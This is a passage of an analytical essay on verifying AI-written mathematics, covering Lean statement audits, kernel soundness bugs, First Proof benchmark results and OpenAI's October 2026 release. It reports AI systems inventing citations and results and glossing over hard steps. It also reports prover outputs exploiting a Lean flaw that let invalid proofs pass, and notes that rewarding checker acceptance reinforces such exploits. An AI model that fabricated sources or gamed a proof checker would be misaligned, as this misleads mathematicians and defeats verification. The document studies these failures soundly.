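A later paper, Zhou's *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (2026), supports OpenAI's conclusion with another counterexample, a pair of different ICC groups with property (T) and the same algebra. Zhou found it with help from GPT-5.6 Sol and had a draft proof by 27 July, before OpenAI's announcement. Both constructions combine an abelian group with a second group that acts on it. OpenAI changes the abelian group and keeps the second group fixed, while Zhou keeps both groups fixed and changes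 the action. Zhou also describes OpenAI's groups as ICC.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, note that the conjecture would now be refuted even if OpenAI's argument had a flaw. But Zhou's pair does not confirm the stronger claim that there is an infinite family. The evidence for that claim is still OpenAI's proof, its Lean check and any review of the statement by specialists.

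The episode illustrates how a formal check can fail to end an argument when few people are able or willing to read what the kernel has checked. It is a poor example of a mistranslation, because nobody has shown that there was one.

### Testing a formal statement

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can certify that a formal statement matches the informal question it translates. They adapt an argument that the philosopher James Fetzer made about software in 1988. To prove the match, a program needs a formal version of the question, but then that version must also be shown to match the question, which is the original problem. At some point a person has to judge whether a formal text means what they had in mind.

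This rules out a proof that a translation is faithful, but programs can still detect unfaithful ones, and several tests do this well.

The simplest way to detect a wrong translation is to look for a proof that should not exist. If Lean accepts proofs of two different answers to a question that has only one, the translation is wrong, as with the problem about sharing candies. A very short proof of a hard theorem is another warning sign. Browning and colleagues asked their AI auditors to look for easy proofs and disproofs for this reason, and the maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI systems on their whole collection. If a system solves a famous problem in a few lines, the maintainers examine the formal statement.

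An auditor can also test a formal statement against special cases and known consequences. If a formal definition of "prime" makes 1 a prime, it is wrong. If a formal version of a conjecture implies something mathematicians have disproved, either the translation is faulty or the conjecture is false. These tests can't show that a translation is right, because a faulty one may agree with the original in every case the auditor tries.

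Another approach is to have two people or systems translate the question separately, then use Lean to prove each version from the other. But if version B is provable on its own, "if A, then B" is provable whatever A is, because the proof can ignore A. By this test, 1 + 1 = 2 would be equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, since both are theorems. *SemantEq* (2026) describes an auditing program that reads the finished proof and rejects it unless every branch makes substantive use of the assumption. The test still misses mistakes that both translators make, such as forgetting to exclude zero.

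Careful reading by an expert is still the most direct method, and it works better if the expert decides what to look for before opening the Lean file. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes that the auditor first write down the claim in its author's words, with its objects, assumptions and conclusion, then record every difference between it and the Lean statement and give a verdict. "Statement changed" overrides all other verdicts, because readers would otherwise think the result answers the author's question. If the claim is too ambiguous to compare, the verdict is "undecided".

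Assumptions that appear in the formal statement but not in the original paper need particular care. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes the formalization of a result in quantum complexity theory. Its audit instructions treat such an assumption as a sign of an unfaithful statement, but have a separate category for assumptions that the theorem seems to need, like those missing from the seven *Annals* papers.

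The difficulty of an audit depends on the theorem. In the Lean community forum discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Rute (2025) suggested preparing reviewed statements of many open problems in advance. Timothy Chow replied that this is more manageable for well-known conjectures than for an arbitrary lemma in a new paper, where an average referee would find it very hard to confirm that the Lean version matches the original.

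Choosing among many proofs of a single statement is one of the easier cases, because one audit of the statement covers all the candidates. Auditing before the search starts is worthwhile, because if the statement has a loophole, the search would use up the computing budget and return a worthless proof.

### When the prose and the formal proof differ

Even when the formal statement is faithful, a translator may quietly correct a faulty prose proof, as LeanSide did with some students' mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT to translate into Lean a faulty argument that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The argument factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1), but ChatGPT produced a valid Lean proof with the correct factors.

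Bastounis and colleagues found a subtler difference between the paper and the Lean files in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. A lemma in the paper controls the first m derivatives of one function by using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest lemma in the Lean files is weaker because it needs m + 5, and its proof uses a different infinite series. They say the Lean check does not support the paper's lemma, but they do not claim that the lemma is false.

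A mathematician who wants to reuse the stronger lemma therefore still needs somebody to check its proof in the paper.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Like any program, a kernel can have bugs. The dangerous kind is a *soundness bug*, which lets the kernel accept a proof of something false. One such proof is enough to make every statement provable, because every statement follows from a contradiction.

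On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed a bug in its proof-checking kernel, which had failed to reject a certain kind of definition that contained an undefined variable. Lean's release notes (2026) credit Patrick Hulin, who found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Only a malicious program running alongside the kernel could exploit the bug, and such a program could already defeat the check in cruder ways.

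A Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture attracted much more attention. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with a positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Ramana Kumar published the disproof, written with AI assistance, on 25 July. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a version of nanoda, the main independent checker, accepted it.

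*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, by skybrian, quotes at length from a postmortem in which Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explained what had happened. Some definitions in Lean build a new type out of other types. For one complicated form of these definitions, the kernel skipped part of its usual type check, so it could miss an expression of the wrong type. Lean's ordinary interface would have caught the mistake, but the "disproof" bypassed the interface and sent the definition straight to the kernel.

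Kiran Gopinathan reduced the long file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. One hour later, the developers posted a fix that added the missing check, and they released a new version of Lean the same day.

nanoda did perform the check that Lean's kernel had skipped. It accepted the false proof because of an unrelated fault, a failure to verify a name in another kind of expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported that fault, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. The false proof therefore passed only an out-of-date copy of nanoda. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the model had seen the report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix, suggested that both bugs came to light at about the same time because models had become good enough to find them.

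De Moura stressed that this bug was in the program, not in the logic that Lean implements. So a corrected kernel can recheck old proofs, and any that did not depend on the bug will still pass.

#### Other bugs

People found more faults once they started looking. Lean's release notes for 10 August list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could affect people who used the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs. The developers also added checks in places where nobody had found a way to cheat.

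The 10 August release still had a bug involving the kernel's record of earlier comparisons. According to Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"*, two different expressions could receive the same short numerical label, and the kernel could then treat a comparison as successful when it should have failed. The developers replaced this part of the kernel with one in which such a clash cannot cause this error.

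In September, Trail of Bits published a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that exploited a fault outside the kernel, in a low-level function for cutting up text. The list of axioms showed that the proof relied on more than the kernel. The developers fixed the function too.

Lean is not unusual in having soundness bugs. AI tools had also helped people find them in Rocq earlier in 2026. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that Isabelle and many other proof assistants have had such bugs, and that a new one could appear at any time.

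AI systems can find faults by accident as well as by looking for them. In 2025, a user noticed that some proofs published with DeepSeek-Prover V2, a model for writing Lean, were invalid. In an old version of Lean, a failed search command could insert `sorry` without a warning. Rewarding a model whenever Lean accepts its proof can reinforce anything that gets a proof accepted, including this fault. The immediate remedy was to check the axiom list, which would have exposed these proofs.

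### Defences against a faulty checker

The first defence is to prevent whoever writes the proof from changing the statement. Lean's developers provide a program called *comparator* for this. A trusted person writes a file containing the definitions and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. Comparator then checks that the submitted work proves exactly this theorem. Redefining the plus sign no longer helps a cheat, because its meaning comes from the trusted file. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) calls this the gold standard for checking formalizations. But comparator doesn't check that the trusted file says what its writer intended, so if the file mistakenly describes a box of height zero, comparator will approve a proof about that box.

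The second defence is to use several kernels. A presentation by Lean's developers (2026) lists the official kernel, written in C++, along with nanoda and nanobruijn, written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. A public test site runs such kernels on the same difficult examples, and any disagreement shows that at least one of them is wrong.

As with language-model judges, using several kernels works only if they make different mistakes. lean4lean shared the Collatz bug because its developers had copied that part of its design from the official kernel, so it would not have caught the faulty proof. Kernels that derived the relevant rules independently did reject the proof that exploited the clash of labels. nanoda would also have rejected the Collatz proof if the user had kept it up to date, so Lean's notes on the July fix recommend updating both programs.

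Sienicki and Sienicki report that OpenAI's August files specify Lean 4.32.0, which came out before both July fixes, so a pass in that version leaves some doubt. The Collatz bug is very unlikely to affect them, since exploiting it takes a peculiar definition that ordinary Lean code cannot produce. Checking the files with current kernels would take some computer time and remove the doubt.

The third defence is to prove that the checker is correct. Kumar helped to write Candle, a version of the proof assistant HOL Light. Candle's developers proved that its machine code follows the rules of its logic. Mario Carneiro and others are working towards a similar proof for lean4lean. Such a proof would have exposed the missing check in Lean's kernel, because the program would not have matched the rules.

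Verifying a checker would not show that its logical rules are free of contradiction. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system as strong as Lean's cannot prove its own consistency. The people who verify a checker also have to trust the verification tool and the hardware. But mathematicians have studied the logical rules for decades, and nearly all the problems so far have come from programs that failed to follow them.

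### Does trust only move?

Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts, believes theorems that Lean has verified, but calls this belief an appeal to authority. In Friedman's view, a mathematician knows a result is true only after studying the argument and being convinced by it. Someone who accepts a Lean certificate instead trusts the people who wrote the kernel and whoever translated the statement into Lean, where they would once have trusted the author of the proof.

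The usual reply is that the software and the statement are much smaller than the proofs. For Carleson's theorem, which is about when a Fourier series adds up to the function it came from, a reader needs to check 170 lines on top of Mathlib, in a project more than a hundred times as long. Many people can read the one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, even though nobody can read 13 million lines of Lean about it.

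I find this reply more convincing for the kernel than for the statement. Every proof in Lean uses the same kernel, so testing it makes all of them safer. When Gopinathan reported the Collatz bug, one repair protected every later proof. But each theorem has a new statement, which someone who knows the subject has to check. The 223 lines about Connes's conjecture are a short read, but few people both understand von Neumann algebras and read Lean fluently.

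A shared definition, like the kernel, can be checked once and then used for many theorems. About a quarter of the 170 lines for Carleson's theorem are due to move into Mathlib, where reviewers will examine them. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using library definitions wherever they exist, but many areas don't have them yet. Browning and colleagues managed to state the main theorems of only 50 of the 207 papers they considered, and they say results in symplectic geometry, for example, are often essentially impossible to state in Lean at present.

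Friedman is also asking for an understanding of why a theorem is true, which a kernel was never meant to provide. A formal proof can give good grounds for believing the theorem without that understanding, and those grounds are enough for choosing a valid proof from a hundred candidates.

### Which problem has caused more trouble

Wrong statements have caused much more trouble than unsound checkers. One collection needed 511 corrections, and 11 of 50 statements were still wrong after experts had written and reviewed them by hand. Fewer than ten soundness bugs were found in summer 2026, usually by people looking for them. The Collatz "disproof", which lasted three days, was a deliberate demonstration.

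These counts are not directly comparable, because a single soundness bug can make any false statement provable, while a bad translation affects only one theorem. Soundness bugs could also become more important if models under pressure to produce accepted proofs get better at finding bugs than developers are at fixing them. But a suspected kernel bug is relatively easy to deal with, because other kernels can recheck the proof, and once someone isolates the fault, everyone can see that it is a bug. Checking a suspected mistranslation may require a specialist who doesn't have time to do it.

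## What experts found when they read AI proofs

Specialists read a few dozen AI proofs closely in 2026. The best record comes from First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on mathematicians' own unpublished results. Its referees had an easier job than the specialist with a hundred candidate proofs, because somebody already had a proof of each result and knew the answer. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 concerns open problems, so its readers have no existing proofs to help them, and they know much less about how many of its proofs are valid.

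### The first batch: ten problems and no marks

The first batch came out in February, when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posted *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research. They kept their proofs, each about five pages or less, encrypted until 13 February. Many of the questions were lemmas from larger papers. The answers had never appeared online or in a talk, so a system could not look them up.

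There was no marking scheme. A question can have several valid proofs or counterexamples, so comparing an attempt with the author's solution is not enough. Abouzaid and colleagues concluded that a human expert had to assess each attempt. In practice, participants posted their attempts online and discussed them there informally.

OpenAI tried all ten problems with an unreleased model and posted the attempts on 14 February. Six days later, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the company said that at least five had a high chance of being correct. It had thought its proof for problem 2 was probably right, but changed its mind after reading the official commentary and other people's analysis.

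OpenAI's staff helped the model, so its score of five out of ten doesn't show what it could do alone. They sometimes suggested retrying a promising strategy, asked the model to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and picked the best of several attempts on some problems. The company acknowledged that a properly controlled evaluation would have been cleaner.

### The second batch: 39 proofs and their referees

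The organisers ran the next test themselves. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of four systems had 24 hours in late May or early June to work on ten new problems without human help. One system was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt per problem. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call a model many times and check its work along the way: ProofCouncil, the UCLA Moonshot Harness and Princeton's Momus. Server errors left ProofCouncil without an answer to problem 6, so there were 39 submissions.

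Thirty experts refereed the proofs, two or three to each proof, without knowing which system had written it. A proof passed if the editors rated it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions. Fixing a gap counted as a minor revision if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to do it without another review, and as a major revision otherwise. Bad writing or missing citations could not make a correct proof fail.

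| System | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 proofs, 17 passed, so referees read about 2.3 proofs for each acceptable one. Excluding Momus, whose developers reported that timeouts had corrupted its run, 16 of 29 passed. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that the best system solved "six or seven" problems. ProofCouncil's proofs passed for six problems, and Abouzaid and colleagues thought it would plausibly have solved problem 6 too, since its main base model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did.

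The time people had spent on a problem did not reliably predict how well AI systems would do on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had spent four to five months on problem 6, about lattices built from trees, and two systems solved it flawlessly. Larry Guth had spent about two weeks, at a third of his working time, on problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, and no system made substantial progress. A specialist therefore can't assume that an AI proof is more likely to be correct because the lemma seems easier.

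#### Where the referees disagreed

The disagreements that Abouzaid and colleagues describe were between neighbouring ratings. One referee asked for minor revisions to ProofCouncil's answer to problem 1, and another found it essentially flawless. The referees debated whether to reject its answer to problem 8 or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a "fact" it attributed to the literature, but one of the two works it cited proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on the missing step and came to think it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. The editors rejected the submission.

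Even correct proofs could be hard to check. All three referees judged the UCLA proof for problem 6 correct and complete, but one found it quite difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated. According to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*, Mohammed Abouzaid said a main finding of the batch was "how hard it is to check these solutions", which took considerable human attention.

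#### Typical errors

The most common complaint was that a submission explained routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest one. ChatGPT's answer to problem 8 was readable and covered the easy material at length. Its justification for the crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important works in the field that had nothing to do with the claim. A referee who skims routine passages and concentrates on the crucial step would find this gap, but a reader who samples pages at random might miss it.

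Some submissions relied on invented results. For problem 4, ChatGPT cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, then deduced the answer in a few lines. It attributed the theorem to one of Guth's earlier papers, but anyone who looked up the paper would find no such theorem there.

Other false citations were much harder to detect. Problem 5 asked whether a certain random process can have more than one *invariant measure*, a probability distribution that the process leaves unchanged. ChatGPT cited a theorem as holding everywhere when it holds only *almost everywhere*, meaning outside a set that the measure gives zero probability. This error invalidates the proof because a second invariant measure could be concentrated entirely on that set. Abouzaid and colleagues noted that a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint the error. ProofCouncil's proof for the same problem was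 valid and new, and it established a stronger intermediate result than the human solution.

In contrast, Momus's answer to problem 4 was easy to reject. Its first page contained two false inequalities about boxes. Scaling a box by c multiplies one side of each inequality by c⁴ and the other by c⁵, so neither can hold at every scale. Momus also tried to prove the wrong answer to problems 1 and 8. For problem 10, it used a made-up definition of the central concept and cited a paper older than the real definition.

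Two systems sometimes made the same mistake. For problem 3, about weighted sums of coin tosses, both the UCLA harness and ChatGPT relied on a lemma comparing weighted sums with plain averages, and attributed it to papers that do not contain it. The referees found an explicit counterexample to the UCLA version and pointed out that even a slightly weakened form of ChatGPT's version would settle a case of an open conjecture. Both systems used GPT-5.5 Pro, so a reader would have been wrong to take their agreement as confirmation.

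Experts also found missing citations. Three systems solved problem 2 by adapting Richard Schwartz's published proof of a related theorem about paper Möbius bands. Two of them reused his labels without citing him, and the third cited his work only as background for another part. All three passed because the mathematics was correct, but Abouzaid and colleagues said that a journal would probably have rejected a human author at once for reusing the labels without a citation.

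At least five of the 19 rejected submissions included a statement that the proof was incomplete. A specialist could set such proofs aside immediately, but the test gave a system no credit for including the statement.

### The third batch: marks below zero

First Proof (2026) introduced negative marks in October to encourage systems to return no answer rather than a wrong one. Thirty experts met on 8 and 9 October to grade proofs of ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most 12 pages. They marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Marks ran from −1 to 1, and a proof counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

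First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists five systems. One was GPT-6 Astra on its own, and the other four were harnesses. ProofCouncil used several models, including two versions of Astra. MerLean also used Astra, and Anthropic's Siege used Claude Opus 5.5. Humanize used Kimi K3, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. Siege returned no proof for problems 3, 4, 8, 9 and 10.

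The last column of the table shows what the totals would be if each correct proof earned 1, every other proof −1, and each blank answer 0. The official marks could also take values in between.

| System | Proofs submitted | Correct | Simplified total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | −2 |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | −10 |

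MerLean solved one more problem than Siege but would rank below it under this rule, because a reader would have had to reject six of MerLean's proofs and only two of Siege's.

Scoring with negative marks measures both how many problems a system can solve and how well it separates its valid proofs from its invalid ones. Suppose a proof has a chance q of being correct. Submitting it earns q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1, marks on average, while a blank earns zero, so submitting is better only if q is above one half. Siege therefore gained by leaving five problems blank unless at least three of its proofs for them would have been correct. If a wrong proof lost c marks instead of one, a system should submit only when q is above c/(1 + c). A specialist who wants to see only proofs with at least an 80% chance of being correct would set the penalty at 4 marks.

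Siege left some problems blank, but the proofs it did give were not especially reliable. Three of the five (60%) were correct, compared with 70% for GPT-6 Astra, which left no blanks. If one more of those five had been correct, Siege would have had the higher rate.

A harness can raise or lower the number of problems a model solves. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra alone but cost $1,888 compared with $36, while MerLean solved three fewer than Astra. Writing and citation were weak even in correct work. The referees found the citations adequate in seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions and four of Astra's, and a third of ProofCouncil's solutions had a negative average mark for exposition.

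### Why the batches cannot be pooled

The June and October batches differ too much for their combined total, 40 acceptable proofs out of 84, to be a useful estimate of how often AI proofs are valid.

| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | about 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | participants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Who judged the proofs | informal online discussion | assigned referees | assigned referees |
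| What counted as correct | no fixed rule | at most minor revisions | a mark of 0.5 |
| A wrong proof | no penalty | no penalty | worse than a blank |

The systems and the way the organisers chose problems both changed between batches. Before the June test, contributors tried their problems on several models, none of which solved any of the ten problems the organisers finally used. That screening lowers the success rate by design. The share of valid proofs in a batch also depends on which systems the organisers admit. Without Humanize, October's share would rise from 23 of 45 to 23 of 35.

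Ten problems are also too few to measure progress precisely. OpenAI's entry got five right in June and seven in October. A system that solves 60% of such problems on average would score five or fewer 37% of the time and seven or more 38% of the time. The difference could therefore be luck, and the scores alone are weak evidence that the models improved. They probably did, since the October problems allowed longer proofs and the run cost less than a third as much.

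Self-assessed results don't belong in the total either. Jiang and colleagues report that in each of two First Proof batches, nine solutions from their harness, Ansatz, passed its own language-model verifier. They caution that these verdicts differ from expert validation and that some came from continued searches.

### OpenAI's release of 6 October

OpenAI published a far larger collection of proofs on 6 October, two days before First Proof's referees met to grade the third batch. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 of them. The company claims to have fully solved about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) and to have solved special cases of another 27%. Only 78 of the results are counterexamples, and most of the others are general proofs that a reader has to follow step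 by step.

About 42% of the results come with a complete Lean proof, which leaves more than 200 without one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the papers on theoretical computer science and related fields, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that, even for the formalized results, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

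Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors less than 24 hours after posting them. Another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics.

Outsiders can learn little about how the model reached its results. OpenAI published the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, outsiders can't see how many attempts failed before one succeeded. That number matters because a pass after many failures is weaker evidence that a proof is correct than an early pass.

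Refereeing the whole release to First Proof's standard of two reports per manuscript would require 1,444 reports on 722 manuscripts. At the eight to ten hours per paper that Greiffenhagen's editors estimated, that is between 11,500 and 14,500 hours, or roughly six to eight years of full-time work for one person. The true figure may well be higher, since one of the manuscripts is 199 pages long. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) likewise describes mathematicians understanding the ideas in all 372 results as something that might happen later.

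### A theorem that rests on two others

Some of the new proofs depend on other new proofs, which makes them harder to trust. A prominent example is the solution to Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers. The problem asks whether a single algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions, but the version for fractions remained open.

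OpenAI's 62-page manuscript argues that no algorithm exists for fractions either. Leech and colleagues point out that it relies on two other new results from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about a case of the Fontaine–Mazur conjecture. No one had independently confirmed either result when they wrote, so a referee could find no error in the manuscript and still not know whether the theorem is proved.

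Let a and b be the chances that the two supporting proofs are valid, and c the chance that the main argument is valid if it may assume their conclusions. If the three are independent, the chance that the whole proof holds is a × b × c. The table shows how quickly this falls when every paper has the same chance of being valid.

| Chance that each paper is valid | Chain of three papers | Chain of six papers |
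|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | 94% |
| 95% | 86% | 74% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% |

To be 95% sure of a theorem that rests on three papers, a reader has to be about 98.3% sure of each.

The same model wrote all three papers, so their errors may not be independent. If each paper has a 90% chance of being valid, the chance that all three are valid is between 70% and 90%, depending on how often their errors coincide. Shared weaknesses raise that chance towards 90%, because errors then tend to occur in the same chains. With shared weaknesses, an error in one paper should also make a reader more suspicious of the other two.

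Checking only the main argument leaves most of the doubt. If each of the three papers has a 90% chance of being correct and errors are independent, confirming the 62-page main argument beyond doubt raises the chance that the whole proof is correct from 73% to 81%. A Lean proof that assumed the two supporting results would do no better. The theorem could still be proved if a supporting proof turned out to be invalid, since somebody might repair that proof, or the main argument might need only a weaker result that is easier to prove.

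A series of papers that build on one another is much safer when the result they all rely on has a formal proof. The 199-page manuscript shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Four other papers in the release cite it. The result has a Lean proof, and its nine-line formal statement uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistranslation. Formalizing a result that many others use removes a doubt they all share, so such results are a sensible place to start.

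### How many of the results are wrong

If each of the three withdrawals and 14 repairs concerns a single manuscript, they affect at most 2.4% of the manuscripts. That figure includes only manuscripts in which somebody had found a fault within four days, and the share that contain a fault could be far higher. How much higher depends on how many manuscripts people had read closely, which nobody has reported.

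Suppose close readers find every fault and choose manuscripts without regard to their quality. The same 17 corrections then fit very different error rates:

| Share of manuscripts read closely | Share of manuscripts with a fault |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 24% |
| 5% | 47% |

Checking by means other than expert reading suggests that mistakes are common. Nie and colleagues ran OSVerify, their method of proposing errors and then confirming them, on 11 OpenAI preprints and found mistakes in all 11. OpenAI's internal models had missed these mistakes, and Nie and colleagues think human experts might have needed substantial effort to find them. If the 11 preprints were a random sample, one could be fairly confident that at least three quarters of such preprints contain a mistake. But the preprints came from especially difficult and important areas, including the Langlands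 program, so the rate elsewhere may be lower.

A mistake in a paper may be a wrong constant or a missing condition that takes one line to correct, so it does not necessarily make the main theorem false or unproved. If the release's papers resemble the 11 preprints, they need review, but the preprints provide no estimate of how many main results fail.

The number of problems OpenAI tried is another reason for caution. The model produced nothing publishable on more than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems. If the company's checks had passed an invalid proof on 1% of those, about 36 of the 372 published results would be wrong, or nearly one in ten. At 0.1%, about four would be. OpenAI hasn't published a false pass rate for its checks, so readers can't tell which figure is closer.

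The evidence is much stronger for results with Lean proofs than for manuscripts that have no Lean proof and that no specialist has read. For the results with Lean proofs, the remaining doubt is mostly about whether the theorems are stated correctly in Lean.

Checking a random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate than relying on whatever corrections happen to arrive. If 10% of the results without Lean proofs were invalid, 30 of them chosen at random would all be valid only about 4% of the time. If referees found no errors in 30 such results, that would be good evidence that the rate is below 10%. A sample of this size is feasible, since First Proof brought together 30 referees for two days to read 39 proofs of at most 12 pages each. OpenAI's longer manuscripts would take more time.

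## Whether wrong results crowd out right ones

Readers who reject a wrong proof still lose the time they spent on it. Many mathematicians therefore fear that AI will produce so many wrong or worthless papers that sound work becomes hard to find, even if nobody believes the wrong ones. Whether this happens depends on how many papers arrive, how many of them are valid and how well readers can sort them before reading.

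### The arithmetic of crowding out

Suppose the readers in one field can check 100 papers a month and pick them at random. Authors submit 120 papers a month, 60 of them valid, so readers find 50 valid papers on average. Then AI tools raise submissions to 1,200 a month, and none of the extra papers is valid. Readers still check 100 papers and authors still write 60 valid ones, but only one submission in 20 is now valid, so readers find five valid papers a month instead of 50.

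In general, suppose N papers arrive, V of them are valid, and readers can check C. As long as N is at least C, readers find C × V/N valid papers on average. The table shows what happens if readers get a filter or if some of the new papers are valid.

| Papers submitted | Valid papers | Filter before reading | Valid papers found | Share of valid papers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | none | 50 | 83% |
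| 1,200 | 60 | none | 5 | 8% |
| 1,200 | 60 | TNR 58%, FNR 5% | 11 | 18% |
| 1,200 | 60 | TNR 95%, FNR 5% | 50 | 83% |
| 1,200 | 600 | none | 50 | 8% |
| 1,200 | 1,080 | none | 90 | 8% |

A filter with a TNR of 95% passes 57 valid papers and 57 invalid ones, which undoes the tenfold increase. OSVerify, which deliberately used weak models, rejected only about 60% of invalid research-level proofs at that FNR. A filter of that quality recovers only a few of the lost papers.

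The model also fails if the share of valid papers rises. If half of all 1,200 papers are valid, readers find as many valid ones as they did before the increase, and if 90% are valid, they find more. But in either case a valid paper has only an 8% chance of being read, because that chance depends on the number of papers and not on their quality. When AI writes mostly correct papers, valid papers therefore lose readers mainly to other valid papers.

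The model exaggerates the damage in one respect, because it assumes that every paper takes equally long to check. If readers can reject an invalid paper in a tenth of the time they need to confirm a valid one, they find all 60 valid papers before the increase and about 34 after it. Invalid papers therefore crowd out valid ones mostly when their errors take days to find.

### Why unknown authors lose most

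Real readers who can't tell good papers from bad ones judge each paper by the average quality of papers like it, rather than choosing at random. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described this effect in the market for used cars, where buyers who can't recognize a good car will only pay the price of an average one. A mathematician may be willing to spend two days on a paper that has an even chance of being valid, but not on one with a 5% chance. A sound paper can therefore lose readers just because more of the papers like it are wrong.

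Authors with a good reputation are partly protected. Suppose established authors wrote 50 of the original 120 papers, 40 of them valid, and unknown authors wrote the other 70, 20 of them valid. Readers who first check all 50 papers by established authors, then 50 of the others, find 40 valid papers in the first group and about 14 in the second. If the 1,080 extra papers all come from unknown authors, readers still find the same 40, but the other 50 papers they check now include fewer than one valid paper on average. The total falls only from 54 to 41, so readers might hardly notice that they had almost stopped finding valid papers by unknown authors.

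In the press release for a declaration on AI and mathematics, reproduced in Silicon Reckoner (2026), the Fields medallist Peter Scholze says he generally tries to avoid reading AI-generated text. He does so because he thinks mathematical ideas need to grow in a human community, not because the text is unreliable, but a correct AI-written paper still loses him as a reader.

### How fast submissions are growing

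The best figures come from arXiv, the website where mathematicians and many other scientists post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions therefore doubled over eight years and nearly doubled again in the next two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators.

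These figures cover all subjects. For mathematics alone, *Where will all the papers go?* (Craven, 2026) reports that the monthly number of papers rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, an increase of 56%, which is far from tenfold. If submissions in the model rose by 56% and none of the extra papers were valid, readers would find 32 valid papers a month instead of 50. If half the extra papers were valid, they would still find 50. The count of papers cannot show which assumption is closer to the truth.

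Craven, a professor at the University of Birmingham, gives a reason to expect many valid results. By September, commercial models could produce a respectable 20-page paper on a minor problem with little human effort, and he was coming to trust AI-generated mathematics almost as much as human work. He estimated that he could probably create two papers a day and read them carefully enough to believe that any remaining errors were subtle.

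The evidence from one conference is much less encouraging. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) describes serving on the committee that chose papers for the 2027 meeting of SODA, a leading algorithms conference. SODA received about 50% more submissions than it expected. Of the 42 papers Kretschmer had to review, at least 12 were of low quality and relied heavily on AI. If those 12 were all beyond what SODA expected, they would add 40% to the other 30, which would explain most of the increase.

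Six of the 12 were so obviously bad that Kretschmer did not send them to other reviewers. The other six were harder to detect. Experts gave one positive scores after reading its polished first few pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance. SODA's rules do not require committee members to read beyond the first ten pages, so authors can put all their effort into those pages. Another group of authors admitted that they had never read their submission. They had wanted to see whether an AI-generated paper could get past human referees, and planned to train their paper-writing model on the referees' comments.

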